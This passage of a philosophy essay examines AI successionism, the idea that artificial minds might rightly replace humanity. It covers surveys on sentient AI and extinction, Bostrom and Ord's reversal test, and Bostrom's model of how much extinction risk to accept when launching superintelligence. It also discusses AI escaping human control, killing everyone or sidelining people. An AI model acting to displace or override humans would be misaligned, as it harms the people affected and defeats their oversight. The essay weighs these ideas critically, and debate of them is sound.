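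In *Humans First* (2022), which reports six studies with 2,217 participants, Caviola, Schubert, Guy Kahane and Faber tested whether adults favour humans only because they think humans have richer minds. Most participants still put humans first when the researchers described the animals as having equal or more advanced mental capacities, though greater capacities did make some difference. So telling people that the successors would be cleverer and feel more deeply might persuade a few of them to favour the replacement, but probably not most.

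Many participants in *Humans First* also thought that members of any species should put their own kind first. This is close to Williams's view, because it doesn't rank humans above anyone else. Others thought that humans have greater value.

These dilemmas are about rescuing individuals who already exist. If a woman saves a child rather than a hundred pigs, we don't learn whether she thinks it would be good for a new civilisation of happy beings to come into existence.

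### What people want for sentient machines

Americans seem wary of creating artificial minds that can feel. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 1,099 adults who closely matched the national census. In that survey, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. About one in six thought sentient AIs already existed.

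Many of these people would still want such an AI treated well. *Digital Minds* cites an earlier survey by the same institute in which 71.1% said sentient AIs should be treated with respect and 57.4% supported welfare standards for them. The two views are compatible, because someone can want a being treated with respect without wanting it to be created.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults as well as the AI researchers whose forecasts were discussed earlier. Both groups were divided on whether to protect the welfare of AIs with subjective experience for the AIs' own sake. Support for protecting these AIs was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Large majorities thought the AIs should be accountable for their actions, but far fewer supported giving them political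 rights such as voting. People who are reluctant to let AIs vote probably would not want AIs to replace humanity.

Answers depend heavily on wording. In that survey, 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. Pauketat and colleagues found more than twice as much support for a ban on sentient AI, but they used different wording and left out people with no opinion. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) found that describing an AI as sentient changed people's reactions more than describing it as autonomous did. A good survey about humanity's replacement would therefore have to make clear that the successors can feel, and participants would have to believe it.

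The results also depend on whom researchers ask. When Pauketat and colleagues repeated their 2024 survey with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, support for the ban was 57% instead of 66%. The Prolific participants were more liberal, less religious and more used to AI. Schubert and colleagues recruited their British participants through Prolific, and Coleman and colleagues recruited their American participants there too, so those results may not match what the wider public thinks.

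Pollsters have more often asked whether AI will end humanity than whether it should. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is probably too strong, since people can dread extinction and still worry more about their rent. Coleman and colleagues' participants ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight priorities, below reducing poverty and improving healthcare, though most thought extinction would be bad.

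Even Faggella seems to think that successionism is rare. When Brad Carson objected to it at the "Worthy Successor" symposium, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

### Whether the present level is the best one

Even if nearly everyone preferred the plateau, they might prefer it only because it is closer to what they have. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. In both groups, about nine in ten kept what they had. Since Knetsch had decided who got which, differences in taste are unlikely to explain this, and the students seem to have preferred whatever they already owned.

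Reading a few sentences about the long-term future also changed people's answers, more than doubling the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people hadn't thought about the future until someone mentioned it. But a different prompt, such as a reminder that people who are never born won't miss anything, might have had the opposite effect. They also found that participants who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but people who are good at such puzzles can still be wrong about ethics.

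Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect a bias towards things as they are in *The Reversal Test* (2006). It goes roughly like this:

1. Take something that could increase or decrease, such as human intelligence, and suppose someone thinks that increasing it would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
3. If they say yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
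4. If they can't give a good reason, suspect that they favour the present level because it is the present level.

Someone might want humanity to stay on the plateau because they think cleverer people would be worse off. But they probably wouldn't want everyone to become less intelligent either, so that few people could follow a novel or learn a second language. They would have to explain why the present level is the right one. The test doesn't challenge satisficers, who don't claim that the present level is the best.

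Sometimes there is a good explanation for why both more and less of something would be worse. With much more oxygen in the air, fires would spread faster, and with much less, we would struggle to breathe, because our bodies are adapted to roughly the present amount. One reply to Bostrom and Ord is that evolution has similarly adjusted human abilities to suit us. Bostrom and Ord share Shiller's doubt that evolution made us happy, and add that our circumstances have changed since those abilities evolved. A brain that needed an extra meal a day might have killed one of our ancestors in a famine, but most people today could get the extra food.

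Another reply is that change is burdensome or dangerous even if the higher level would be better. Bostrom and Ord point out that we bear the burdens of a transition once, while the benefits can last indefinitely. That answers the concern about burdens well, but it is weaker against the concern about danger, because an attempt to improve humanity that killed everyone would also have permanent effects. Danger is probably the best explanation a defender of the plateau can give. But it doesn't imply that the present level is ideal, so it would no longer justify stopping if people found a safe way to continue.

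Cohen wants to keep existing things because they are valuable, and Nebel thinks this can be rational. People who hold this view also have an answer to the third step, as do people who think that some human goods depend on limits. The test can't settle whether these answers are good enough, which is a question about ethics.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which is harder to answer. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can prevent this with a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they originally were unless doctors reverse the treatment. Anyone who would leave the treatment in place seems to think that greater intelligence is better, so it is hard to see why they would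 have refused the treatment if there had never been a chemical. Someone who still favours the original level could reply that they only object to doctors making people less intelligent, but then they would have to let humanity rise above the plateau in this case.

The test is harder to apply to the replacement, because humans and their successors aren't two points on a scale. But we can reverse the exchange. Suppose flourishing successors already lived on Earth, and someone proposed that they die out so that humans who would never advance could live here instead. A person who would refuse both this exchange and the original one seems to favour whoever is already there. The reason could be a bias like that of Knetsch's students, Cohen's principle, or the view, held by many participants in *Humans First*, that each species should favour its own.

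### Why the replacement might appeal to people

People who favor the replacement also have reason to distrust their own judgment. Kulveit (2025) argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionist ideas could spread whether or not they are true, because they make people feel better. Many people who build advanced AI have heard that it may escape human control, but they also want to think of themselves as good. People are also sad to imagine machines making their talents unnecessary, and frightened to imagine machines killing everyone. Successionism offers relief, because if the machines are our worthy heirs, then the people building them are heroes and the future will be good.

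On this account, people combine ideas they already have, such as guilt about how humans treat animals, opposition to racism and the belief that history has a direction, and the most comforting combinations spread, so nobody has to invent the ideology deliberately. Moravec, who built robots and disliked the prospect of being upstaged, fits the account fairly well. In a passage Kulveit quotes, Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people because he considers future machines "our progeny".

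One example doesn't establish a general theory, though. Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people close to AI development. Dreksler and colleagues found that 17% of AI researchers and 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. This difference fits Kulveit's theory, but the researchers may just know more about AI or enjoy working on it. A person can also be willing to build such a system without wanting it to replace anyone.

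A commenter on the essay objected that one could write much the same about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. This seems fair. People who warn that AI will kill everyone can also think of themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about ideas of doom.

Kulveit's account gives us a reason not to treat successionism's popularity among AI developers as evidence for it, but it doesn't refute Shiller's argument, because whether the premises are true doesn't depend on who finds them comforting. Kulveit also believes successionism is false, and gives some direct objections in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day, then act as if they had shown that the forms we are likely to get would be good. This is a more serious problem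 for successionists than the comfort they get from their view.

Someone who favours replacing humanity with artificial successors can also test their own motives. Suppose biologists discovered that octopuses would develop a very happy civilisation if humans left them the Earth, and that their lives would be as good as those of any artificial successors. Someone who favours the replacement only because the successors would flourish should be equally willing to make way for the octopuses. An AI engineer who would make way only for machines must also care about something else. He may just be proud of his work, which is a form of partiality too.

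## What can be said to people who do not share transhumanist hopes

Suppose a retired bus driver likes her life, wants her grandchildren to have children of their own, and has no wish to live for a thousand years. She has heard that artificial minds might one day flourish in humanity's place, and the idea does not appeal to her. Someone who wanted to justify the replacement to her might try to prove her wrong with an argument that any reasoner would have to accept. They might instead look for a reason in something she already cares about. Or they might propose terms that she couldn't reasonably reject even if she never shared their hopes.

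### A proof that binds every reasoner

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If one of these claims is that the replacement would be better, the bus driver could be wrong about it, just as she could be wrong about the distance to Mars. We might naturally hope that a proof would then convince her and anyone else who followed it.

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument could convince every possible mind. He considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are so many that any claim about all of them has an astronomical number of chances to be false. But a claim about a vast set can still be true, as there are infinitely many prime numbers above two and all of them are odd. His better point is that minds are physical systems, so if one mind accepts an argument, another could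 reject it.

The same is true of arithmetic, as *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out. An engineer could build a machine that always output five as the sum of two and two, and this wouldn't cast doubt on the correct answer. So Yudkowsky's argument shows that a moral claim could be true without persuading everyone, but it doesn't refute moral realism. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a sore foot on Wednesday. A realist can say that this man has a reason to avoid the agony even if nobody can ever convince him of it.

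The bus driver feels pain, loves particular people and accepts ordinary logic, which a mind picked at random from the trillion-bit collection might not. An argument might therefore persuade her even if it would have no effect on a paperclip maximiser. But someone still has to produce that argument. The cases for replacement in earlier sections all use at least one premise that careful people deny without any error in logic, such as the claim that extra happy lives make the world better. A realist can insist that one side must be wrong about this, but can't yet prove to her which.

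### Reasons that start from what someone cares about

In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Williams defends the view that Savulescu attacked, that a person's reasons depend on what sound deliberation could reach from their existing motives. He calls these reasons internal. External reasons would apply to people whatever they cared about, and he doubts that there are any. Deliberation includes correcting mistakes, finding better means and imagining vividly what something would be like, so people don't always have reason to do what they feel like doing. Williams gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that actually contains petrol. The man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, because he wants to only through a mistake.

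Williams takes his example of a supposed external reason from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, the family can call Owen ungrateful, but he has no reason to pursue a military career if no amount of sound thinking would lead him to want one. A successionist who tells the bus driver to make way because the universe is heading towards greater intelligence is in much the same position as Owen's family.

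Christine Korsgaard replied to Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) that people sometimes fail to be moved by reasons they have, for example because they are angry or depressed. An argument may therefore give someone a reason even if it doesn't move them. What sound deliberation can reach also depends on what reason requires. If reason requires us to be impartial, then impartial reasons apply to everyone. This is a fair point, but the successionist would still have to prove that reason requires impartiality, which was the first task.

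Looking for internal reasons is more promising, though it can lead in either direction. If the bus driver spent ten years living next door to a funny and kind artificial mind, she might come to want such minds to have a future. An AI engineer who imagined the last human school closing might find that he wanted humanity to continue. Neither would have to be mistaken, and a justification that worked for one might not work for the other.

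### Terms that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). This theory holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. We test a principle by comparing the objections that individuals could make to it, one person at a time. In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving painful electric shocks. The station could rescue him at once by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match, or leave him there until the match ends. No viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to an hour of agony, and Scanlon doesn't let the viewers add their objections together, however many millions are watching.

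On this view, no number of happy successors could justify killing the bus driver, because her objection to dying would be as strong as an objection can be, and successors who never came into existence couldn't object. Contractualism gives living people the protection that the total view lacks, but it does much less to protect humanity as such. Finneron-Burns, whose view of extinction came up earlier, applies Scanlon's theory when she locates the wrong of extinction in what happens to people who exist. If everyone accepted a gentle decline, nobody would be left to reject it. Scanlon says his theory covers only what people owe one another, so there could be other reasons to regret the end of humanity.

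In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls observes that free people will always disagree about religion and about what makes life worth living. He thinks that when they settle a constitution or basic rights, they should rely on what he calls public reason, meaning reasons that others could reasonably be expected to accept as free and equal citizens. A government could defend spending on dementia research in these terms, but it couldn't justify winding humanity down on the grounds that the universe is meant to produce more intelligence, or banning all artificial minds merely on the grounds that God made human beings irreplaceable.

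Someone who is certain that trillions of happy lives are at stake may think Rawls's view gives up far too much to keep the peace. But other people are just as certain of incompatible things, and his view at least stops whoever controls the police from imposing their beliefs on everyone else. Deciding who counts as "reasonable" is a more serious difficulty. A successionist could complain that Rawls's definition of the word already includes respect for existing citizens, and in a sense it does.

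### What widely shared premises support

Many arguments for technological progress need no transhumanist premises, and the bus driver may already accept several of them.

Someone who does not share transhumanist hopes probably wants doctors to cure disease and prevent early deaths. People who dislike the thought of living for centuries usually still want to be alive and well next year. This is a reason to continue medical research, and so counts against a strict plateau. It might also lead to very long lives, because there may never be a disease that people would rather leave uncured. But it does not support replacing humanity, because a hospital that exchanged a man with dementia for a healthy stranger would not have treated anyone.

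The wish to be safe from natural disasters supports keeping, and probably improving, the technology that protects us. In 2022, for example, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. If a disaster were certain to kill everyone, many people who oppose replacing humanity might still want to leave behind minds that remembered us. But that would not be a reason to replace humanity when it could survive.

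Parents already choose vaccines and schools for their children, and some choose an embryo without a fatal disease. If they may do this, it is hard to see why they should never be allowed to choose a safe genetic change that would give a child a better memory. It follows only that they *may* choose it, within the limits of the child's own interests. Even if such choices eventually produced the new species that Rueda imagines, nobody would have had a duty to take part. The same freedom would let the bus driver's grandchildren have ordinary children if they wanted to.

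Concern for animals supports closing factory farms and sometimes supports new technology. Several European countries have dropped bait containing rabies vaccine for wild foxes, which spares the foxes a horrible death and protects people. If machines ever feel pain, the same concern will support treating them decently.

Most people also accept duties to future generations, such as leaving a tolerable climate and not burying dangerous waste where someone will dig it up. These duties give us reason to look after whoever comes next, and perhaps to make their lives better than ours, but not to have more descendants or a different kind of descendant.

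These premises support different amounts of progress, but they are all poor arguments for replacement because each is about what would be good for someone who exists or will exist, such as a patient or a child.

### The interests of people now alive

The most detailed argument of this kind is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper about when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom has often written about the distant future, but here he takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom therefore thinks that launching superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette.

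His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today can expect to live for about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old for as long as they lived, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

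which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If a successful launch would only raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Waiting a year then raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a gain that the year's deaths almost cancel out. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which clearly outweighs the deaths. The table shows how long it is best to wait at this rate of safety progress.

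| What the model assumes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, and each extra year adds less to a long life | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

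Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military projects, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

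The best time to launch AGI also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. People alive today, as a group, also have different interests from humanity over the long run. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluded that people who care about their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity as a whole.

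### Whether the surgery suits the patient

In a forum thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out much of what ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. He complained that Bostrom treats the patient's preferences as irrelevant and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can work out the consequences for her without deciding for her. He also said that he sees the person-affecting perspective as only one part of a more plausible view.

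Oliver Habryka made the related criticism that the interests of existing people include what happens after they die, because they care about it. He was confident that almost any politician would think it catastrophic if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. That is true, but someone can spend most of her money on herself and still be horrified at the thought of having no descendants.

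Caring even a little about future generations changes the results a lot. Another commenter reran the model behind the first row of the table, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years. People would still expect to live about another thousand years.

The bus driver may not want those years at all. One commenter asked whether we should reason from the preferences of committed transhumanists when so many people find the prospect of biological immortality repellent. Bostrom discusses the view that a life is already full at about seventy, and suspects that it appeals to people mostly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would have given up at most a month of a remaining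 year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

Bostrom's formula also applies to someone who gives the extra centuries no value. If *q*₀ is how good life is before the launch and *q*₁ is how good it is afterwards, she should accept a risk of at most 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁. If she expects life to become a tenth better, the limit is about 9%. If she expects it to be no better, or worse because she will no longer understand the world around her, she shouldn't accept any risk.

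The model also uses averages. A commenter pointed out that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the longer lives. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to roughly one in 78,000. Even that risk would be too high for everyone else, who would gain no extra years. A contractualist would ask what the launch offered each person, and would not accept a gain in the average as justification.

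In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. Another critic took this to mean that, under the simplest model, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" because of that model, which covers only life expectancy. He added that holding a lottery to kill people may be different from letting technology progress. He is right about both, but his reply means that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

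There may also be other ways to get the medicine. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait fifty years for AI to become safer. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, even though it would greatly change his conclusions. For someone who wants cures and has no interest in superintelligence, that estimate is probably the most important number missing from the paper.

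Accepting all of Bostrom's assumptions would not give a reader a reason to want humanity replaced. He leaves digital minds with moral status for later work, along with aliens and theology, calling these matters "arcane". If the AI kills everyone, his model assigns zero value to what follows, however happy the machines might be. Violent replacement is therefore the disaster risked by launching the AI, which he compares to a patient's risk of dying in surgery. A gentle decline of humanity after everyone now alive had died would count neither for nor against the launch.

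### Starting from the pain of animals

The bus driver might be easier to persuade if she already cared about animals. Suppose she gave up bacon after watching a film about a pig farm, and she agrees that a pig's pain matters for the pig's own sake and, by the argument from irrelevance, that it matters as much as an equal pain of hers. The table shows what else she would have to accept to reach each further conclusion.

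| Conclusion | What she has to add |
|---|---|
| The successors' pain would matter | The successors could feel pain |
| Their happiness would matter too, once they existed | Pleasure counts as well as pain |
| It would be good for them to exist | Their lives would be good on the whole, and creating good lives makes the world better |
| The replacement would be better than the plateau | Goods in different lives add up, and there would be enough of them to outweigh everything lost with humanity |
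| Someone should bring the replacement about | People could know all this well enough to act on it, the successors couldn't have most of these goods while humans remained, and nobody's rights would stand in the way |

She could easily accept the second row, since most people who pity caged pigs also like seeing pigs roll in the mud. Accepting the third row would require a new commitment, because her concern for animals doesn't commit her to regretting that nobody bred more happy pigs. That concern might make her less willing to create any new minds if she thinks about what usually happens when one species creates another for its own purposes.

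She might still have other reasons to accept the premise about creating good lives, perhaps because she thinks it was good that life began on Earth. She would then have to decide how much she values humanity's continued existence. Her loyalty to humanity, of the kind Williams defends in "The Human Prejudice", could reasonably affect that decision without requiring her to give up any of her beliefs about pigs.

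None of the additions in the table includes the claim that people should live longer, become cleverer or overcome the limits of their bodies. Someone could therefore reject transhumanism and still conclude that happy successors would be better than we are. And a transhumanist who hopes to live for a thousand years has a strong personal reason to object to being replaced.

### What is owed to people who refuse

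A bus driver who doesn't want to live for a thousand years can turn down the treatment without stopping her neighbour from having it. If she doesn't want artificial grandchildren, her family can have biological ones. But she can't opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, so asking her about that is much more important.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to a thousand, would think the question crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He gives no survey evidence. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

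Majority support isn't what consent means in Bostrom's own comparison with surgery. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses just because most of the others on the ward voted for it. Majorities do decide many things that affect everyone, including speed limits, which also lead to some deaths. But a speed limit exposes each person to a small risk in return for something almost everyone uses. A one-in-five chance of killing everybody is a far greater risk, and a person who gained little from the launch could reasonably reject it even if most people were in favour.

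Refusing can also lead to deaths. A man dying of motor neurone disease might say that he will die because people like the bus driver insisted on waiting. Commenters in the thread on Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether delaying a cure harms the people who would have received it. One compared a government that stops companies from developing medicines to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another answered that you can't sue a scientist for retiring a year before making a discovery. A ban is more like the gun than the retirement, because it stops people who are willing to help. But governments also stop surgeons from using methods that might kill everyone else in the building, and a patient has no right to such an operation.

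People who refuse can insist that nobody kill them or gamble with their lives without their agreement. They can also insist on being free to have human children and on keeping enough land and other resources to raise them. In return, they should choose the restrictions that hold back medicine the least, and they shouldn't prevent other people from changing themselves safely. Neither the bus driver nor an enthusiast for enhancement could reasonably reject these terms, it seems, though they would argue about what was safe.

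Children and people not yet born can't consent to the choice, and many of them will live with the result. This counts against both an irreversible replacement and a permanent plateau, as does Bostrom's worry that we may be confused about what is valuable.

### Whether coexistence makes the choice unnecessary

If those terms held, humans and other minds would probably share the universe, and neither would have to make way for the other. There might be plenty of room, since the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars. If successors left humanity the Sun and everything that orbits it, they would give up at most one hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars, and nearly all the good that, on an impartial argument, replacement would bring would still be available. Anyone who wants to *bring about* the replacement would then lose a premise they need, that successors couldn't have most of that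 good while humans remained.

A strict total utilitarian would still regret leaving the Sun to humanity, because the energy used by a few billion farmers could run vastly more minds in computers. But anyone who doesn't already hold this view is unlikely to be persuaded that it's regrettable to leave humanity one star out of a hundred billion.

We can be less confident that coexistence would last. In the thread on Bostrom's paper, a commenter recalled someone's suggestion that a few powerful people with generous impulses would set up "nature preserves" where everyone else could live happily. He wondered why most people would end up there rather than somewhere with a less pleasant owner. Another commenter asked how veganism was doing. Humans have long known that pigs can suffer, but most pigs have benefited little from that knowledge. The commenters were discussing powerful humans who control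 AI, but the same worry applies to successors.

Humans might not need to control the successors to live well beside them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could remain in control of what they care about, such as food, friendship and their children's education, without giving orders to any machine. They would need to be able to change their goals as well. Bernal's human zoo fails this test, because its inhabitants could never decide to leave a place they didn't know they were in. Chin and colleagues also think control requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and humans might not have enough if the far more capable successors changed their minds and got in the way.

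Some people would therefore want a say over the successors' character or how powerful they become before agreeing to live beside them. That request is reasonable before the successors exist but more awkward afterwards, because minds that can ask for and give reasons would also be entitled to terms they couldn't reasonably reject.

Coexistence would let everyone avoid choosing between the plateau and the replacement, as long as there was room for both and each side kept its word. Humans who wanted to stop advancing could do so while others carried on, and a woman whose husband was forgetting her name could still get the cure from those who had carried on. But coexistence wouldn't settle which future is more valuable. If the successors one day needed the Sun's energy to keep a trillion of their own alive, the two sides would have to decide how much of it humans could fairly keep.
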